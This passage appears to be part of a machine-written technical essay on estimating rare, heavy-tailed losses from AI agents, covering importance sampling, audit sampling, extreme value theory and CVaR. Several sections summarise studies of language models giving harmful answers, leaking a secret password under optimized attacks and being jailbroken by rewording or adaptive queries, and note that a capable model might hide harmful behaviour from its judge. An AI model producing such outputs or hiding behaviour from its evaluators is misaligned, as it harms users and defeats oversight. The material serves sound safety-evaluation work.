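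Lam and Meesena's solution is to start from a decision whose extreme risk is already low. The algorithm then converges reliably if the step size is well chosen and rare events are sampled efficiently. Ordinary sampling needed 10,000 times as many draws per step to be equally stable. For the company, this suggests starting with an agent that has very limited access and relaxing the limits gradually. However, the theory assumes light tails, so it does not establish that the method works for Pareto losses.

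### Fitting the ordinary losses

Without such a term, robust training is still useful for fitting ordinary losses. In a review of 10,000 actions, each catastrophe raises Model B's sample average by 100 dollars, so the average can't be used to measure a saving of 1 dollar on routine work. Median-of-means measures that saving almost perfectly, so an engineer can rely on it when trying to make file handling or e-mail cheaper.

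Because model B saves a dollar per action, it is the better choice only if a million-dollar loss occurs less than once in a million actions. To establish this with 95 percent confidence from records alone, the company would have to review about 3 million actions and find no such loss.

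## Sampling the rare failures on purpose

Experts reviewing 3 million random actions would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. They would find catastrophes faster by reviewing suspicious actions, but the average loss of those actions is far higher than the average for all actions. Importance sampling draws rare cases more often than they occur and corrects for this by giving them less weight in the average. Owen (2018) calculates in *Monte Carlo* that without such a method, estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within about 10 percent takes about 100 billion draws.

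### The weighted average

Let a(x) be the probability that case x arises in ordinary use, and L(x) its loss. The expected loss μ is the sum of a(x)L(x) over all cases. The analyst draws n cases from a different distribution b, called the proposal, and computes

(1/n) × (L(x₁)a(x₁)/b(x₁) + … + L(xₙ)a(xₙ)/b(xₙ)).

The ratio a(x)/b(x) is the weight of a case, so a case that the proposal draws ten times too often gets a weight of one tenth. The expected value of one term is the sum, over all cases x, of its value L(x)a(x)/b(x) times its probability b(x). The b(x) cancels, which leaves the sum of a(x)L(x), or μ. The estimate is therefore unbiased, as long as the proposal can draw every case that contributes to the expected loss.

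The choice of proposal affects only the variance. If losses are never negative, the best choice is b(x) = a(x)L(x)/μ, which draws cases in proportion to probability times loss. Every weighted loss then equals μ, so the variance is zero. In the two-valued example, this proposal would draw a catastrophe 99 percent of the time. The weighted loss would be 1,000,000 × 0.0001/0.99 for a catastrophe and 1 × 0.9999/0.0099 for an ordinary action, both about 101. One draw would be enough, but nobody can build this proposal without already knowing μ.

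An approximation to the best proposal can help a great deal, even when the losses have infinite variance. For Pareto losses with α = 1.5, the best proposal is another Pareto law, with tail index 0.5. If the analyst uses 0.75 instead, the variance of a weighted loss is 3, and 1,000 draws estimate the mean loss, which is also 3, with a standard error of 0.055. At a tail index of 1 or more, the proposal draws extreme losses too rarely, and the variance is infinite again.

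That calculation requires the distribution of losses, which the company doesn't know. But the company can compute the weights if it samples from a log of past actions, because each of the N logged actions has an ordinary probability of 1/N and the company decides how likely each one is to be reviewed. The sample then estimates the average loss in the log, so the log has to be long. A log of 10,000 actions may well contain no catastrophe, in which case no sampling method can find one. A log of 10 million actions contains about 1,000 catastrophes, and the standard deviation of its average loss is only about 3 dollars.

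### A flag for dangerous actions

Suppose an automatic check flags 1 action in 100, and the flagged actions include every catastrophe. One flagged action in 100 is then a catastrophe, so a review of 1,000 flagged actions finds about ten. Unflagged actions always cost 1 dollar in this example, and the estimate is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (average loss of the flagged actions reviewed).

Each catastrophe found adds 10 dollars to the estimate. The standard deviation of a flagged loss is about 99,500 dollars, so the standard error of the estimate is 0.01 × 99,500/√1,000, or about 31 dollars. The standard error for 1,000 random actions is 316 dollars, and reducing it to 31 would take about 100 times as many actions. About one in 23,000 samples of 1,000 flagged actions would contain no catastrophe, compared with nine in ten samples of 1,000 random actions.

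The company should use the plain average here. Even with ten catastrophes in the review, median-of-means at δ = 0.01 would usually still estimate the average flagged loss at 1 dollar.

Suppose the flag misses half the catastrophes. If the company doesn't know this and still reviews only flagged actions, its estimate centres on 51 instead of 101. A larger review makes the result more misleading, because it narrows the interval around the wrong value. After 10,000 flagged actions, the usual 95 percent interval would run from about 37 to 65, which excludes the correct value of 101.

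To remove this bias, the company has to review some unflagged actions too. Each group now contributes about half of the expected loss, so it might review 500 of each. Since unflagged actions are 99 times as common, each one reviewed gets 99 times the weight of a flagged one. A catastrophe among them would add 1,980 dollars to the estimate, but only 2.5 percent of samples of this size would contain one. The rest would still give an estimate of about 51 dollars. The estimate is now unbiased, but its standard error is 316 dollars, no better than for 1,000 random actions.

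The even split is a poor choice because losses vary within both the flagged and unflagged groups. The best number of reviews for each group is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its losses, which here means about 91 unflagged and 9 flagged actions in every 100 reviews. The table gives the standard error under the best split of 1,000 reviews.

| Share of catastrophes the flag misses | Standard error |
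|---|---|
| none | 31 |
| 1 percent | 63 |
| 10 percent | 129 |
| 50 percent | 245 |
| no flag, random review | 316 |

So the catastrophes that the flag misses soon determine the accuracy of the whole estimate. To choose the best split, the company also has to know roughly how many catastrophes the flag misses, which it can learn only by reviewing unflagged actions.

A common safeguard is the defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of cases from the ordinary distribution. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2. Owen shows that the variance is then at most about twice that of ordinary sampling, plus a term that is small when losses vary widely. The mixture limits the damage from a bad flag but loses some of the benefit of a very good one.

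### The same method in auditing

The company could have a cheap model estimate how much harm each action could cause, which can be more precise than a yes-or-no flag. It could then make the chance of review proportional to the estimate. Financial auditors have long done something similar with the recorded value of transactions.

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) describes monetary unit sampling, in which the auditor draws individual euros from an account at random and examines the invoice or balance that contains each one. An invoice for 10,000 euros is therefore 100 times as likely to be selected as one for 100 euros.

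If the account totals M and an item with recorded value v is overstated by e, its weighted error is e divided by its selection probability v/M, which equals M times the overstated fraction e/v. That fraction cannot exceed 1, however heavy-tailed the values are. If 1,000 draws include no overstatement, then by the rule of three the overstated share of the account is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. This upper limit is valid because no item can be overstated by more than its recorded value.

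The company can copy this method for payments, since a mistaken payment usually loses no more than its amount, but a deleted database has no recorded value to sample by. Auditors face a similar problem with accounts, because an item recorded at zero has no chance of being drawn. AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* advises testing zero and negative balances separately, and the Irish standard requires that every item have some chance of selection.

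The standard also requires auditors to project the errors they find onto the whole account. They may leave an error out of this projection as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has made them highly certain that it is unrepresentative, and they must still consider its effect. A trimmed mean would drop the largest errors without any such investigation.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies how an auditor should use an AI system's forecasts of which transactions are wrong. Ideally, the auditor would draw each transaction in proportion to its misstated amount. If the forecasts are known to be accurate, the auditor can draw in proportion to the transaction's value times its forecast misstated fraction.

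If the forecasts' accuracy is unknown, Shekhar and colleagues recommend drawing transactions by value alone and using the forecasts only to reduce noise. After each draw, the method compares the transaction's forecast with the average forecast that the sampling scheme would produce. This difference averages zero, so adding any multiple of it, fixed before the draw, leaves the estimate unbiased. The multiple depends on how well earlier forecasts matched the auditor's findings, and it shrinks towards zero if they were useless. These results come from simulated accounts, but the design suits the company well, because bad forecasts make the method somewhat less efficient but leave the confidence interval valid.

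*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) applies the idea to vote counts, where errors are also usually zero or small but occasionally large. It describes drawing batches of ballots in proportion to the largest error each could contain. For an AI agent, the counterpart to that largest error would be the most damage an action could do given the agent's access, which is often easier to establish than the damage it is likely to do.

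### Rare failures of language models

Developers can also apply importance sampling to a model's behaviour before release. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in simple mathematics problems and found that errors cluster around particular values. For one model and problem, 82 percent of the failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method uses the failures it finds to choose which values to draw more often, and mixes in ordinary draws to limit the importance weights. Uniform sampling needed up to 156 times as many model runs for the same precision.

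The method has to find some failures before it can learn from them. Kim and colleagues report results only where failures were frequent enough to estimate reliably. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input for the rarest events, so it returns an estimate of zero.

A model may also respond differently to the same input each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They took one answer per request by choosing the most likely next word or word fragment at each step, then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request. A second model judged whether each answer was harmful.

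| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 percent | 99.5 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 percent | 74.0 percent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 percent | 63.9 percent |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 percent | 27.1 percent |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 percent | 17.9 percent |

To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues sampled from altered versions of the models that give harmful answers more often. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. These estimates matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and its advantage was greater when the fault was rarer.

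The brute-force figures are a weak check when harmful answers are very rare. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 answers will contain no harmful ones 37 percent of the time. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a brute-force estimate of zero from the comparison. They also report much smaller estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 samples cannot confirm. The evidence is therefore good for probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 but weak for probabilities far below 1 in 10,000.

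Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rephrasing one request to Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. A developer therefore needs a realistic sample of wordings. Extreme value theory can then help extend the results to requests outside that sample.

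### When the weights explode

Long outputs make the weights harder to control. A language model produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the weight of an output is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. Suppose the proposal makes every token of some harmful output 10 percent less likely than the original model does. The weight is then (1/0.9)^50, or about 194, after 50 tokens and nearly 10²³ after 500.

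Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. Let h be the share of the proposal's outputs that fail, and V the variance of the weights among those failures, divided by the square of their average. The variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, is

(1 − h + V)/(hn).

h is small when failures are scarce under the proposal, and V is large when the proposal covers some kinds of failure poorly. A proposal that makes failures more common therefore helps only if it does so fairly evenly across the different kinds of failure.

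Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in a million and can happen in two equally likely ways. The proposal raises the probability of the first to 50 percent and leaves the second unchanged. In a run of 1,000 draws, about 500 outputs fail in the first way, all with the same small weight, and the estimate is usually about half the true probability. One run in 2,000 also contains a failure of the second kind, which makes the estimate about 1,000 times too high. The formula gives a standard error of 22 times the true probability, compared with 32 times for ordinary sampling. If the proposal split the 50 percent evenly between the two ways, the standard error would be about 3 percent of the true probability.

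In nearly every run, the analyst would see hundreds of failures with identical weights and conclude that the proposal was excellent. Yang and colleagues stress that an analyst cannot tell from the observed weights whether the proposal covers failures it has not produced. The flag that misses half the catastrophes has the same problem. Owen gives a similar example, in which an automatic search for a proposal should find two regions where a rare event occurs but finds only one, so the estimate is about half the true value.

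Sometimes the weights reveal a problem. Owen uses simulation to estimate the chance that a software project of ten tasks, which takes about 18 days on average, will take more than 70. Making every task four times slower produced many late projects, but one of the 10,000 simulations received 43 percent of the total weight, and the whole sample was worth only about five equally weighted simulations. Slowing only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 simulations, the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 1 percent of that value, and the variance was about 1,200 times smaller than under ordinary sampling.

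Yang and colleagues tested their method on 319 events, using two small models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in an output of up to 50 tokens. These events are harmless, but they allow an accurate check. At each step of an ordinary output, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Adding up the target token's probabilities until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, even if the token never appears in that output.

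For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token outputs, the smaller model needed about 1,100 samples to bring 95 percent of the estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even including the work of constructing the proposal, this reduced computation about 950-fold. With only 128 samples, 95 percent of estimates for events with probabilities down to 1 in a billion were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

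The gains were much smaller for events that could happen in more varied ways. When an output had to contain three given tokens in any order, the method reduced computation by a factor of at most about 11, and ordinary sampling took less computation for the more common combinations. The larger model also had larger errors. It is therefore unclear how well the method would work for an agent that can destroy a database through hundreds of different sequences of actions.

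Yang and colleagues measure accuracy by how many times too high or too low an estimate is, because the mean squared error can mislead. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of only 1, while one that is ten times too high has an error of 81. A method with heavy-tailed weights can therefore almost always miss the failure and still look accurate until a run happens to include an enormous weight, which is the same problem that heavy-tailed losses cause.

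*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no separate proposal distribution. It samples only from the original model, but periodically shifts effort to unfinished outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks. It depends on recognizing such outputs before they are finished, so a failure that starts in an unexpected way remains hard to find.

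### Frequency without severity

The language-model studies use a judge or a fixed rule to mark each output as a failure or not, then estimate how often failures occur. The judge can be wrong, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge, and a capable model might hide harmful behaviour from it. Even a perfect judge would not measure how much each failure costs. If the company knows that its agent wipes a database once in 10,000 actions, but the damage could be anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million dollars, the expected loss is between 10 and 1,000 dollars per action.

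The size of the harm has to come from other sources, such as repair bills, contracts or insurance claims. The weighted average can include these amounts, as it does in auditing. But a proposal that makes all failures more common by the same factor does not make their costs less heavy-tailed. With a tail index only slightly above 1, the average cost of even 1,000 priced failures would usually be below the true average.

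## Extrapolating from observed losses to larger ones

A company that has worked out the cost of 1,000 of its agent's failures has no direct evidence about failures costlier than all of them. It can estimate how likely such failures are using extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima and of losses above high thresholds. The method fits a curve to the largest recorded losses and assumes that larger ones follow the same curve.

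### Peaks over a threshold

The peaks-over-threshold method sets aside every loss below a high threshold u and models how far the remaining losses exceed it. In the mid-1970s Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved that, for a large class of distributions, these excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β is in dollars. The shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is, and for a power law it equals 1/α. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/β), and a negative ξ means losses have an upper limit. The average excess is β/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

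If the excesses over u follow this law exactly, so do the excesses over any higher threshold v, with the same shape and a scale of β + ξ(v − u). An analyst can therefore refit the law at several thresholds and check that the shape stays roughly constant. Choosing u involves the same trade-off as choosing how many losses to use in the Hill estimator.

Suppose a review of 10,000 actions contains 100 losses above 1,000 dollars, and the best fit to them has ξ = 0.7 and β = 1,000. The largest loss in such a record is typically about 35,000 dollars. The estimated probability that an action costs more than a million is

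0.01 × (1 + 0.7 × 999,000/1,000)^(−1/0.7) ≈ 0.00000086,

or about 1 in 1.2 million. Losses above the threshold average 1,000 + 1,000/0.3, or about 4,333 dollars, so they contribute 43 dollars per action to the expected loss.

With r losses above the threshold, the standard error of the shape parameter ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√r, which is 0.17 here. The 95 percent interval for ξ runs from 0.37 to 1.03. The table shows the results for shapes across that interval, each with its best-fitting scale.

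| Shape ξ | Scale β | Expected number of the 100 losses above 10,000 | Chance that an action costs over a million | Contribution to expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 1,200 | 3 | 1 in 540 million | 29 |
| 0.53 | 1,100 | 4 | 1 in 12 million | 33 |
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1.2 million | 43 |
| 0.87 | 900 | 7 | 1 in 270,000 | 79 |
| 1.03 | 800 | 9 | 1 in 100,000 | infinite |

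The first and last rows differ by a factor of three within the range of the data, but by a factor of about 5,000 at a million dollars, which is about 30 times the largest recorded loss. The Hill estimator would give a standard error of 0.07 for the same shape parameter, but only because it assumes an exact power law above the threshold.

Knowing the maximum possible loss makes the expected loss much less uncertain. If no error can cost more than a million dollars, the contribution in the last row falls from infinity to 72 dollars, and the whole range is 29 to 72 dollars.

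### The shadow mean

When the fitted shape is above 1 but the loss has a ceiling, the fitted law gives an infinite mean that cannot be right. Taleb and Cirillo proposed a way round this in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*. They transform each bounded loss y, which lies between L and H, into an unbounded one:

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the values of z, then transform the fitted distribution back and compute its mean. This mean is always finite, and they call it the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data.

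Cirillo and Taleb applied the method to their record of wars since AD 1. They first multiplied each death toll by the growth in world population up to 2015, which raised the Second World War's toll from 73 million to 228 million. They set H at 7.2 billion, the world population. The transformation hardly changes the toll of any recorded war (228 million becomes about 231 million), but it would turn the toll of a war that killed 99 percent of humanity into 33 billion. The fitted shape for wars above 145,000 deaths was 1.59. The table compares the resulting shadow means with the plain averages.

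| Wars with more than | Sample mean, millions of deaths | Shadow mean, millions of deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 deaths | 12.8 | 36.8 | 2.88 |
| 145,000 deaths | 17.7 | 36.9 | 2.08 |
| 500,000 deaths | 28.8 | 56.5 | 1.96 |
| 1,000,000 deaths | 39.5 | 65.5 | 1.66 |

Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the plain average seriously understates the danger of war. An upward correction is plausible, because a sample from a very heavy tail usually lacks the largest events, but its size is uncertain. Applying their formula to their published shape and scale parameters for the 145,000 threshold gives about 30.5 million instead of 36.9 million. Moving the shape parameter two standard errors either way and refitting the scale gives estimates from 16 to 51 million, a range that includes the sample mean.

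The first two rows of the table also conflict. The sample means imply that about 28 percent of wars above 50,000 deaths fall below 145,000. If wars above 145,000 deaths average 36.9 million, those above 50,000 should average about 26.5 million, not 36.8 million. The estimated mean therefore depends considerably on the choice of threshold.

The evidence for a very heavy tail is firmer. When Cirillo and Taleb resampled the wars at random, the shape parameter was above 1 in more than 99.5 percent of the samples. Raising H to 9 billion changed the shadow mean by only about a tenth.

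The form of the transformation matters much more than H. Cirillo and Taleb later used the same method for epidemics in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), and Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, objected that nothing justifies this transformation. Corral kept Cirillo and Taleb's tail index of 0.617 and calculated the average toll of epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths under other assumptions about the upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation gave 25.7 million. Cutting the power law off sharply at the world population gave 17.9 million, and letting it fade out exponentially from a hundredth of the world population gave 2.6 million. We can't tell from the recorded epidemics which is right, because the assumptions differ mainly at death tolls larger than any observed.

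In Corral's simulation and in a direct calculation for a Pareto tail, a sharp cut-off gives a lower mean than Taleb and Cirillo's smooth transformation. Taleb and Cirillo had argued that it would give a higher one. The smooth transformation raises the mean because it puts a large probability close to the ceiling. In the fit to wars, about 30 percent of the wars that kill more than half of humanity kill more than 99 percent of it. Wars that kill more than half of humanity account for about 45 percent of the shadow mean, although no recorded war has killed more than 19 percent of humanity. Corral concludes that calculating such means is pointless and that analysts should use other measures of risk.

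The adjustment for population is also open to dispute. It multiplies the 13 million deaths usually attributed to the An Lushan rebellion by 30, which makes the rebellion larger than the Second World War. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) studied battle deaths from 1816 to 2007 and found little evidence of a decline in the raw numbers, but the period since 1945 did look less violent after adjustment for population.

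Fitting one tail to 2,000 years of wars also assumes that the distribution of their sizes has stayed the same. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tests this assumption by drawing sizes for 95 wars at random from one unchanging distribution and comparing the results with the record. Researchers still disagree about whether the distribution has changed. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) reports that Spagat and van Weezel found evidence of a change after 1945 or 1950, but only for some definitions of a large war. Several decades without a very large war are weak evidence of a change. In Cirillo and Taleb's raw data, wars with more than 5 million deaths are 93 years apart on average, so if they occur at random, the chance of sixty years without one is about 52 percent.

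### Forecasting a language model's worst response

AI developers can check some extrapolations by running more queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that a model gives a particular harmful response to each query. This probability can be informative even if the model refuses in every test. They used a small evaluation to forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set of queries.

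Their method converts each probability into a score, −log(−log(probability)), and assumes the scores have an exponential tail, the case ξ = 0. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are, and extends the line.

Suppose the line puts the highest probability at 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) for 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for 1,000 queries. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The exponent for 10,000 queries is then 2.67, which gives a forecast of about 1 in 460. The forecast for 100,000 queries is about 1 in 60.

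Jones and colleagues generated queries on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and tested two Claude models from 2024, along with their base versions. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal fitted to all the scores. If the 72 percent and the 1.7 average describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal.

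Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is easy to compute but covers only one of many ways to give dangerous information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word. 75 percent of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. Angell and colleagues also obtained reliable forecasts for unseen requests, but their deployment set was only slightly more than twice the size of their evaluation set.

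The method did worse on prompts that people had written. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, the typical forecast for each model was 5 to 246 times too low at the deployment size where that model's forecasts were worst.

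Schwarzer and Niekum attribute such errors to noise in the highest scores of a small evaluation, a true tail that may curve away from the fitted line, and rare kinds of input that occur in deployment but may be missing from the evaluation. A generalized Pareto fit can follow some curved tails, but it cannot account for missing kinds of input.

They propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast becomes accurate. At each training step, they split a large set of tasks into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the worst deployment scores from the small set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. Without further constraints, this training can make the model more predictable by making it worse. In one run, the highest probability that the model leaked a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore uses only the parts of each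 update that lower a risk score.

In the password experiment, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so about 87 percent of evaluation sets of 44 prompts would contain none. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold and made leaks far less likely. In a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid traps, the error fell 14-fold, about as much as it did with ordinary training for higher reward.

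The first attempt on the toxic prompts made the models reply mostly with asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error to about a third, and the model still answered ordinary questions normally. But the method needs risk scores for large training sets that include the rare kinds of input, so a developer can use it to make known kinds of failure easier to forecast, but not to discover unknown ones.

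### Learning from data without extremes

In *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, Chang and Sapsis (2025) study models trained on data without extreme events. They total a model's errors by weighting each one by how often its input occurs, and errors in opposite directions cancel. They consider a model whose total error on ordinary inputs is at most a fraction C of its total error on extreme inputs, where C is less than 1. The ordinary errors can then offset only part of the extreme ones, so the predicted mean is off by at least (1 − C) times the total error on extreme inputs. The predicted distribution of outcomes is at least that far from the true one, measured by the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

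In the two-valued example, a model that predicts a loss of 1 for every action has no error on ordinary actions and an error of 999,999 on one in 10,000. The bound is then about 100, the difference between the predicted mean of 1 and the true mean of 101. The theorem assumes that the model does badly on extremes, so it does not prove that every method must. It shows how much this failure distorts the predicted distribution.

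Their remedy adds a penalty to training when the distribution of the model's predictions differs from a reference distribution. The reference may come from physical theory, from outcomes recorded without their inputs, or from an assumed extreme value law. The model then has to predict some extreme outcomes, even though its training examples include none.

The reference distribution does not determine which inputs cause the extremes. In a test with two input variables, Chang and Sapsis trained on 100 points that avoided a hidden peak. The new method predicted high values, but the location of the predicted peak varied widely across 20 training runs. In a test on US rainfall, it predicted heavy rain that ordinary training missed, but sometimes in the wrong place, and in one case when no extreme had occurred. These tests mostly used the true distribution as the reference, and a user would rarely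 know the true distribution. For the company, the method could spread a known rate of database losses over the agent's actions, but it could not estimate that rate or reliably identify the dangerous actions.

### Training on a fitted tail

A fitted tail can also replace a noisy estimate of a training objective. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) trained neural networks to hedge a stock option by trading the underlying stock to offset what the option's seller may have to pay. They trained the networks to minimize CVaR at the 99.9 percent level, the average loss in the worst 0.1 percent of cases. For one network, they estimated this average directly from the simulated losses. For the other, they used a generalized Pareto fit, or the direct estimate when no threshold passed a statistical test.

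On 100,000 ordinary market scenarios, the two networks performed almost identically, with an average hedging error of −1.31 for both. On 3,000 scenarios from the most extreme 0.1 percent of option payoffs, the average error was 17.49 with the direct estimate and 10.03 with the fitted tail. The fitted tail's advantage persisted when the number of training scenarios varied from 50,000 to 400,000.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that this does not reduce overall risk by the same amount. The extreme scenarios occur one time in 1,000, so the improvement changes the overall average by less than 0.01. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the fitted tail made early training faster and steadier, but both methods reached about the same CVaR.

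Their way of fitting the tail would also be a poor choice for very heavy-tailed harms. It calculates ξ from the average excess Ȳ and the variance S² of the excesses:

ξ = 1/2 − Ȳ²/(2S²)

The estimated shape is always below 1/2, so the fitted tail has a finite variance whatever the data. For losses with α = 1.1, the true shape is about 0.91, so the estimate would be far too low.

### When extreme losses have a different cause

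In the hedging simulation, large losses come from sudden jumps in the stock price, which occur in about 2.5 percent of scenarios. Even the smallest training set contained more than 1,000 scenarios with a jump, and the extreme scenarios were mostly larger jumps of the same kind. Extrapolation works well under these conditions.

The company can check whether its own losses are similar by finding the cause of each large loss. If all 100 losses above 1,000 dollars were mistaken payments, the fitted tail describes mistaken payments. If they had several causes, the company may need to fit each cause separately. It can also fit the tail to older records and check how well the fit predicts the largest losses in newer ones. These checks cannot detect a cause that has not yet produced a loss.

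Suppose the agent also wipes the customer database once in 10,000 actions, at a cost of just over a million dollars. A review of 10,000 actions has a 37 percent chance of missing this failure. If it does, the analyst would report a chance of 1 in 1.2 million for a loss above a million dollars, which is more than 100 times too low. Even the highest estimate in the table, 1 in 100,000, would be ten times too low. The true expected loss per action would be about 100 dollars higher than the fitted estimate. The nuclear record may contain a real case of this kind, since four accidents released far more radiation than the Pareto law for the other eleven predicts.

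Jones and colleagues forecast the worst query in a random sample from a fixed distribution, but they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. An attacker who finds a wording that partly works can refine it and get a dangerous response in far fewer attempts than forecast. The attacker can also repeat the best query, so a failure that is rare among ordinary queries may become common.

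Extrapolation can also fail when the deployment changes. Cirillo and Taleb note that an ancient war in Italy could not have harmed people in Australia, whereas a modern war could reach everyone, so old wars are doubtful evidence about the largest possible new ones. Similarly, an agent's past losses are doubtful evidence about its largest possible losses once it gains access to a payment account. In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the others. The original model's squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

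Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common overall measures and still have very different worst cases. If 2 inputs in a million are of a new and dangerous kind, a deployment of a million inputs has an 86 percent chance of containing at least one, while an evaluation of 10,000 inputs has only a 2 percent chance.

A limit on how much more common large losses can become after a change would help the company forecast them. For example, if it can establish that losses above any high level will be at most ten times as common, it can forecast the worst loss in a million new actions as if they were 10 million old ones. But it has to justify the factor of ten from what it knows about the agent's new access and users, because the old record contains no losses from the new conditions.

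## Quantiles, tail averages and capped losses as substitute targets

If the company can't justify any assumption about the far tail, it can't reliably estimate the expected loss, but it can still judge its agents by another number. Holland and Haress (2020), in *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, point out that minimizing the expected loss involves an implicit value judgement about how much typical mistakes count compared with rare, egregious ones. The usual substitutes are a quantile, CVaR and the average of capped losses. Each involves a different value judgement, and the substitutes that give more weight to the tail are generally harder to estimate.

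### Quantiles

The q-quantile of a loss, called value-at-risk in finance, is the smallest number x for which P(X ≤ x) is at least q. Every distribution has one, even if its mean is infinite. For a Pareto loss, the quantile equals (1 − q)^(−1/α), so the 99 percent quantile is 4.6 for α = 3, 21.5 for α = 1.5 and 316 for α = 0.8.

In a review of 10,000 actions, the 100th largest loss estimates the 99 percent quantile. The number of losses above the true quantile averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 10, however heavy the tail is, so the true quantile lies between roughly the 120th and the 80th largest loss with 95 percent confidence. For Pareto losses, with n actions and quantile level q, the relative standard error is about 1/(α√(n(1 − q))), or 12 percent in this review at α = 0.8. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, use a bound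 on the probability that the estimate is off by a given amount. The bound falls exponentially with n and needs no assumption about the tail, but it depends on how many losses lie near the quantile, because the estimate can move a long way through a region with few losses.

A sample can give a valid upper limit on a quantile, but not on the mean. The largest of n losses equals or exceeds the q-quantile with probability at least 1 − qⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, n has to be about 3/(1 − q), the rule of three again, or about 3,000 actions for the 99.9 percent quantile and 300,000 for the 99.999 percent quantile.

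The drawback of a quantile is that it does not measure the size of the losses beyond it. In the two-valued example, the 99.9 percent quantile is 1 dollar whether the rare error costs a million dollars or a billion. A company that compared its two models by this number would choose model B, because model A always costs 2 dollars.

Quantiles can also hide a risk that is split into parts. Suppose two independent agents each cost 1 dollar in most months, but each has a 0.6 percent monthly chance of a million-dollar catastrophe. The 99 percent quantile of each agent's monthly loss is 1 dollar. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.2 percent, so the 99 percent quantile of their combined loss is about a million dollars.

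### The average beyond the quantile

CVaR is the average loss within the worst fraction 1 − q of cases. It can't hide a risk in this way, because the CVaR of a total is never more than the sum of the separate CVaRs. For losses that are never negative, it lies between the mean and the mean divided by 1 − q, so it is finite exactly when the mean is. For a Pareto loss with α above 1, it is α/(α − 1) times the quantile. If the minimum loss is 1, the CVaR at the 99 percent level is about 7 for α = 3, 65 for α = 1.5 and 724 for α = 1.1.

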